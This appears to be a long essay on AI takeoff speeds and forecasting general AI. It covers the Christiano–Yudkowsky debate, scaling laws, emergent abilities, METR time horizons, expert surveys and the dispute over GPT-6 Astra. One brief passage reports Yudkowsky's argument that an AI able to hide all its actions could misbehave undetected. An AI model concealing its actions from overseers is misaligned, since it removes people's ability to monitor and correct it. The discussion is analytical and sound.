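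Yudkowsky has often compared AI to a nuclear reactor. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that he is referring to the point at which a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to highly reactive, not to the power of bombs. Near that point, a tiny change in the pile makes an enormous difference to what it does. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations, but if each leads to 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion.

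But Fermi's team wasn't surprised. They built their reactor in layers, measured the neutrons as it grew, and predicted roughly which layer would start the reaction. They could do this because they had a good theory of what was happening inside. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes the point that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but we can't use the line to predict what will happen when it reaches a given height.

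### Reasons to expect a jump near general AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that general AI will bring a jump in progress. The group found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

One argument for a sudden leap is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. If so, AI might be mediocre until somebody finds it and then suddenly be very good. AI Impacts judged this argument weak, replying that people have invented many simple things and that jumps are rare anyway. That reply is now weaker, because Grace later found jumps to be more common than she had thought. AI Impacts also noted that researchers may already have the algorithm in today's neural networks. In that case, further progress would depend mostly on more computing power, which usually arrives gradually.

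Another argument for sudden leaps is that a small improvement can matter enormously if it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts also called this argument weak, and answered it with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to build it, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. This reply seems right when everyone knows where the threshold is. But if nobody knows, nobody will spend the extra money in advance, and the first company to cross the threshold may get a much better product for very little extra money.

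The most common argument for a sudden leap compares humans with apes. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft, so a small change in the brain seems to have made a huge difference. AI Impacts replied that evolution selected for surviving and getting on with others, not for engineering skill, and that early humans may have been only slightly better than other apes at the things evolution selected for. People may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than individual cleverness. The group thought the argument was weak but said further research could make it compelling.

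The last main argument, about spare hardware, is that a company with enough compute to train the first general AI could immediately run a vast number of copies of it. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused, because the copies would replace running copies of a slightly worse program. That describes today's companies well, since they already run their current models on enormous numbers of chips. But if general AI came from a new paradigm, as Byrnes expects, the program it replaced might be much worse. AI Impacts accepted that copying could amplify a jump with some other cause.

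The group was also unconvinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion, because many processes reinforce themselves but very few grow fast enough to take over. It also considered the idea that the first system to match people at everything will far exceed them at some things, just as a car that drives safely may be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. The group answered that people usually start using a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do when they let computers choose the route.

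### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world gradually. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised both sides in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano's main argument is that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal, so people would see it happening. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

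Yudkowsky replied that a worse version of a technology may exist without mattering. An hour before Fermi's reactor started, his pile almost worked but produced next to no power. The Wrights built earlier machines, but none was an aeroplane that flew 20% as well. Yudkowsky added that two AIs might be almost equally capable and still have completely different effects. An AI able to hide 95% of its actions would have reason to behave itself, while one able to hide everything could misbehave undetected. He also expected regulators to keep many useful systems off the market, so the intermediate stage might hardly affect the economy.

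Korzekwa's work mostly supports Christiano. He found that the first versions of technologies are usually terrible, and that nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. He attributes this exception to the cost of uranium and plutonium, which gave the designers a strong reason not to use any on a crude test device. AI developers can train small, cheap models before large ones and usually do, so in this respect AI is more like the laser, whose first version was of little use.

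Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the evolution of humans from apes implies for AI. Christiano gave much the same answer as AI Impacts, but added that companies, unlike evolution, look for useful abilities. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they have probably made it already. Yudkowsky replied that evolution turned an ape into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so small changes that improve many abilities at once must exist, and AI researchers might come across one. I think Christiano's argument is stronger for known improvements, but companies can't exploit a change that none of them has thought of.

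### What would settle it

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such four-year doubling. He thought ordinary growth would continue until a sudden end, which people might not survive. A four-year doubling would therefore count against Yudkowsky, and a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one would count against Christiano. Neither has happened. World output grows by about 3% a year, and doubling in four years would take about 19%.

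The test measures speed more than smoothness. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can do the same work as people. In it, people always produce 1 unit a year, and AI output starts tiny and grows at a constant rate.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Total output four years before the first one-year doubling | At the start of that doubling | One year later |
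|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 1.01 | 2 | 4 |
| Grows tenfold | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.25 |

Suppose AI output grows at a steady rate until the whole economy doubles in a single year. If AI output triples every year, the economy almost doubles in the four years before that, and a little growth in what people produce would complete the doubling. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the economy grows by only 13% in those four years. AI output grows smoothly in both cases. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. It reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

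Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about a question that would be settled sooner, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard, solving five of the six problems. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the result is weaker evidence for a jump, because slightly worse systems from Google DeepMind had finished one point short of gold a year earlier.

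Christiano also argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Events in 2026 fit this so far. AI now does some of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but people still supervise it and often have to step in. How long that stage will last is unclear. Christiano also expected weaker systems to cause alarm, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Yudkowsky had warned that governments would respond slowly to alarming events, as he thought they had to COVID-19, and a voluntary accord is roughly what he would have predicted.

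AI Impacts' yardstick is also less useful when progress is this fast. Recent measurements suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, ten years of progress would be thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a jump if a company got one year ahead, even though its model could then do, for example, 128-hour tasks while its rivals' models could only do 16-hour ones.

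## Can trends and forecasts show when general AI is near?

Researchers can predict some things about an AI model quite accurately before training it, such as how well it will guess the next word of a text. But they find it much harder to predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do, and people define general AI by the work it can do.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of zero.

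In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and compute. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. The most widely used version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the constants from smaller training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is not perfectly predictable. With the exponents that Hoffmann's team found (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above *E*, if developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more data.

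According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Predictions from scaling laws need care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models with many settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. With only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256, they got an accurate one, starting from models of four million weights. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

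Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss leaves out what most people want to know, which is what the model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues accept earlier evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities, but add that those abilities can be hard to predict.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

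Another of their examples is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the design changes they had proposed, and it beat chance. So even a model's developers could mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in its design.

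Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the answers. They marked the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but it improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many digits were wrong. They also set more problems, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will probably score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

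Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared when models were graded with one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks, loss improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought harsh marking was an incomplete explanation and didn't help anyone predict when a score would rise. Other scientists made a similar objection to the 2023 paper, telling Quanta Magazine that it didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Even if a curve looks smooth once all the models exist, it may have been hard to predict from the first few.

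### A task with fifty steps

In much useful work, one mistake ruins the whole task. Suppose such a task has 50 steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 0.5% of the time, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

| Success at each step | Success at the 50-step task | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
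| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

A rise in the success rate on single steps from 90% to 99% looks modest, but it can turn a system that is useless at a task with many steps into one that usually completes it. Predicting that change from single-step tests requires knowing how many steps the task has and how the errors combine. Nobody has such a list of steps for a scientist's or a manager's job.

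The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that language models must fail at long answers, but it also implies that small gains in reliability can let models complete much longer tasks.

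Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the chance of success stays the same from step to step. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named the words one at a time, and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

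Models trained to reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem with earlier mistakes. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. A forecast based on careful measurements of the older models' errors would have badly underestimated the newer models, because the new training changed how errors built up.

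### Predicting particular abilities

Researchers have also tried to predict scores on individual tests, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On others, scores got worse, showed no trend or improved suddenly. The same test could also show a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

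*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, a neural network that learns from the past scores of openly available models. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tests were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. That is useful to a developer, but a method with a low average error can still miss occasional jumps, which matter most for warning.

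Researchers may get earlier notice by looking inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points. All of them learned to continue patterns that had appeared earlier in the text, but at different points in training. Howe could predict the order in which the models learned this almost perfectly from when each one developed a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token. The simpler mechanism typically appeared about 15% of the training run earlier. This method works only for abilities with a known precursor, and nobody knows of a comparable one for general AI.

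### A steady index and a sudden score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into one number for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses the scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index.

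The index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year. The best score rose from about 143 in December 2024 to 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 in September 2026.

But Epoch AI also estimates that the pace was only about 8 points a year until April 2024. Someone who extended that slower trend from the 137 points that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 would have expected about 153 points two years later. That forecast would have been 14 points too low, or about a year of progress at the faster pace.

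Scores on single tests are far less steady. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard software.

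The index can rise steadily while test scores jump suddenly because each test covers only a limited range of difficulty. In Epoch's method, each equal gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. The table starts with a 0.5% chance of success and triples the odds every month.

| Months after the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
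|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% | 92% |

This is close to what happened on ARC-AGI-3, where the score was about 30% after four months and 63% after a little over five. For the first two months, hardly anyone would have noticed the improvement. But the table's factor of three comes from these results, so the table isn't a successful forecast. In March a forecaster had only scores near zero and no way to measure how fast the odds were rising.

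The software around a model also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. A trend line that mixed the two kinds of score could show a jump even if the model had not improved.

A more basic limit of the index is that nobody knows what score general AI would get. Epoch AI extends the trend to make what it calls a "naive forecast", but this predicts only future scores. At the present pace, general AI would be about a year away if it required 180 points and nearly six years away if it required 250.

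### How far time horizons can be extended

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours of human work. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve to the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

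*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later estimated a doubling time of just over four months.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon that doubled every four months would reach a month of full-time work in about May 2027 and a year of full-time work in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would reach them in about March 2028 and spring 2030.

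Errors in the starting point matter less. METR (2026) calculated in March that very uncertain estimates of human working time might have made the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too high, but it couldn't rule out an error anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay each of those dates by about two months if the horizon doubled every four months.

METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set take people eight hours or more, so the set has few tasks left that the best models often fail. More and longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and pay skilled people to attempt them.

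It is also unclear how the chance of failure changes during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it might be constant for each minute a human would need for the task. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 32-hour tasks 25% of the time and tasks of about five hours 80% of the time. But Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about three hours. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

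Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that time-horizon curves can't show whether an AI's failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, most of the long tasks an AI completes will be easy ones. The failure rate will then seem to fall with task length, even if it is constant within every task. Running each task several times gives more information. For five leading models on METR's older set of tasks, Zhao's analysis suggests that the risk of failure doesn't fall during a task, and may even rise. On the newer set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Until somebody settles this, success on two-day tasks is weak evidence that an AI could complete two-month projects.

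Most of METR's tasks involve software, and horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If those shorter horizons also doubled every four months, they would lag about two years behind software. A system with a one-year horizon in software could therefore still fall short of general AI.

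### The early forecasters

Experts might know things that the graphs leave out. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, most of them made by individuals since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. A third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to seem important but far enough off that few people will check whether the prediction came true. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

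Armstrong and Sotala gave good reasons to expect experts to predict general AI badly. People learn to judge well when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone predicting general AI makes one forecast and may wait decades for the answer. They also distinguished steady work, such as making faster chips, from new insights. A manager can estimate how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new insight.

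Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts predicted the same dates as everyone else, was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

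In Armstrong's new analysis, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of predictions by other AI researchers. This may be because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. So the experts who know most about a project may also be the most optimistic about it.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Its demanding definition of general AI requires a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert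 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, so it makes general AI look nearer than the overall forecast does. On the same assumption, the experts' medians put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel does agree by then gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

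*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

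The AI Futures Project expects general AI much sooner. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes an AI in early 2027 that programs better than the best human and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The group said 2027 was its most likely year, though its median dates were somewhat later. In November 2025 its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he expected general AI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

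| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | General AI, in his own judgment | Around 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes stricter tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
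| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that general AI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, but the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters. It finds that all five have moved their dates earlier in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

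### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on particular tests. In 2021, professional forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50%. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that result in 2025.

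In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon measured by METR to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was the old long-run rate, although METR had already reported a faster one.

Forecasts of general AI itself have more often been too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. By then, METR's best measured horizon was about five hours. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved ten months later.

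The same forecaster can make both mistakes, underestimating how soon an AI will pass a test and overestimating how much passing it will matter. A test has clear questions and a way to mark the answers, while much of a job is working out what needs doing. So when AI passes a test sooner than expected, it is reasonable to predict an earlier date for passing the next test too, but to bring forward the predicted date of general AI by less.

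### Whether a wide range is a warning

The median forecasts for general AI range from 2028 to 2050, and the full range is wider. The expert panel's answers imply about a 40% chance that general AI, under a strict definition, won't exist by 2065. All of these dates are too uncertain to treat as deadlines.

But forecasts can give warning without giving a date. A panel whose latest forecast of METR's time horizons already looks too low puts the chance of general AI by 2039 at one in five. That chance is enough to justify preparing now, but a government still can't know from it whether it has three years or thirty, and a policy that is sensible for one could be wasteful or too slow for the other.

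Trends can reduce that uncertainty as general AI approaches, if it comes from today's methods. Before any system can do nearly all intellectual work, others will probably be able to do month-long projects in many fields. People could measure those systems, although public measurements leave out models that companies haven't released. The warning might still be brief. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would go from a month of work to a year in about 14 months, and another acceleration like the one in 2024 could cut that to seven or eight.

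A new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects would be harder to forecast. Its early versions might score badly on every existing test, as neural networks once did on many tasks. Meanwhile, the published trends, however accurate, might still cover only language models.

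## Who would know first, and would people agree on the signs?

A measurement showing that general AI is near will help only if people outside the company see it, believe it and are willing to act on it. In a 2017 essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for general AI, Yudkowsky predicted that people would keep disputing every sign until a working system existed.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten did. In eight groups of three real participants, somebody reported the smoke in three groups, while the other five groups stayed in the room and coughed.

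If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, at least one did so 38% of the time. Students who stayed often said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley thought each student had looked at the others, seen calm faces and decided that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. He thinks nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person acts calm while watching the others, who are doing the same.

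The experiment was small, and later work on bystanders is less gloomy. After correcting an error in a 1981 review of experiments on helping, Stalder found that when bystanders could communicate only in limited ways, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each bystander in a group may be less willing to act, but more people are there to help. If three people each independently have a 40% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 78%. According to the podcast Skeptoid, headlines about a 2019 study of real public conflicts reported that strangers stepped in about 90% of the time.

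But the signs of general AI are harder to recognize than a street fight. People could reasonably doubt what they were seeing, as the students could with the smoke.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would ignore the smoke often leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky attributes this to common knowledge: everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

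He argues that nothing short of general AI itself will have this effect. One reason is that when a machine does something impressive, people also learn something about the task. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov showed that computers had improved, but it also showed that a program could play great chess without general intelligence. Machines will tend to succeed first at impressive tasks that are easier than people thought, so a sceptic can always say that the task was easier than it looked.

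He also thinks researchers judge the distance to general AI by how hard their own work feels. People at the frontier of a field are always struggling, because their employers don't pay them to do what has become easy, so their work would feel as hard two years before general AI as fifty years before. Everyone outside the best-informed team also judges by what they know themselves, although the date general AI arrives depends on what that team knows.

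Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program knows what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the program has to work out that "it" is the trophy. The Winograd forecast seems to have held, though programs were scoring about 90% by the end of 2019.

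He took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress. That may be a little unfair, because you can be confident that a ten-year-old won't be a surgeon in five years even if you don't know which school subjects she will find hard. But there is good reason to distrust anyone who gives a precise date for general AI and can't say what should happen before it.

Yudkowsky concludes that much of what people call uncertainty about AI is worry about what others will think. Someone who plans to act once the signs are clear will therefore not have acted by the time general AI arrives.

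### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger. She doubts that alarms solve this problem, or that people are waiting for one. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing. The woman on her own got up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in its restaurant, where some customers had apparently been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals.

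She thinks fire alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise. In a school or an office, somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own fear. Much of this help can come in degrees, and some of it already exists for AI. For example, it is easier to tell a friend that AI can now write computer code than to say that AI seems frightening.

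History also has many cases in which people acted without an alarm. A few biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the concern grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Some of their colleagues objected throughout. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then restricted CFCs. The report was a little like an alarm, but it existed only because a few people had already suspected a problem and investigated it.

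These cases show that gradual persuasion can work, but it can be slow. Chemists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed on a treaty to limit them in 1987. AI could change enormously in thirteen years, so someone could accept all of Grace's history and still think the lack of an alarm for AI is a serious problem.

Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. A person who writes that rule years before a fire doesn't look frightened, so embarrassment hardly affects the decision. A government could do the same for AI by deciding now which test results would lead to which restrictions. Anthropic once made a similar commitment, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it was free to withdraw that promise and did so.

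### Signs that came and went

AI has now reached several of what people once treated as milestones, so we can partly check Yudkowsky's prediction. Turing suggested in 1950 that we could judge a machine by whether people could tell it from a person in a written conversation. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, but few people concluded that general AI was imminent.

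The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had a similar reception. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both expected the result to be informative, but people could easily reply that olympiad problems, unlike most work, have definite answers.

The ARC-AGI tests are the clearest case. François Chollet, a software engineer, published the first in 2019 to measure how well a program handles unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on it in December 2024, using a great deal of computing. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the series measures the remaining gap between current AI and general AI, so the tests have to advance as AI does. This is sensible for research, but because passing one test leads to another, none of them can work as an alarm.

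Yudkowsky was right about all of this. Each sign was arguable, and the people who argued had reasonable things to say.

He was less accurate about how people would behave. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep writing articles against worrying about catastrophe even when general AI was almost ready. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned possible catastrophic harm. By the time Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026, it took little courage to say that AI might be dangerous.

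This fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Concern rose gradually, and a few prominent people made concern less embarrassing for others. But the companies kept building, which suggests that embarrassment was not the main obstacle to slowing down. Grace also points out that people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much caution it justifies.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

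People now disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Brockman personally thought AGI had been reached, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

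OpenAI's chief executive had shortly before called AGI an extremely vague term, according to Wu (2026), in the Chinese article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already announced the arrival of AGI once that year. That time he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Such an agent would not be general AI by Byrnes's test, which requires founding and growing a billion-dollar company.

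ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the software that produced its 99.9% score, Astra came close to meeting the efficiency requirement in the foundation's games, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The foundation called this a step change, but said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was general AI. Most jobs differ from its games, which R&D World describes as bounded and deterministic. Each game has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

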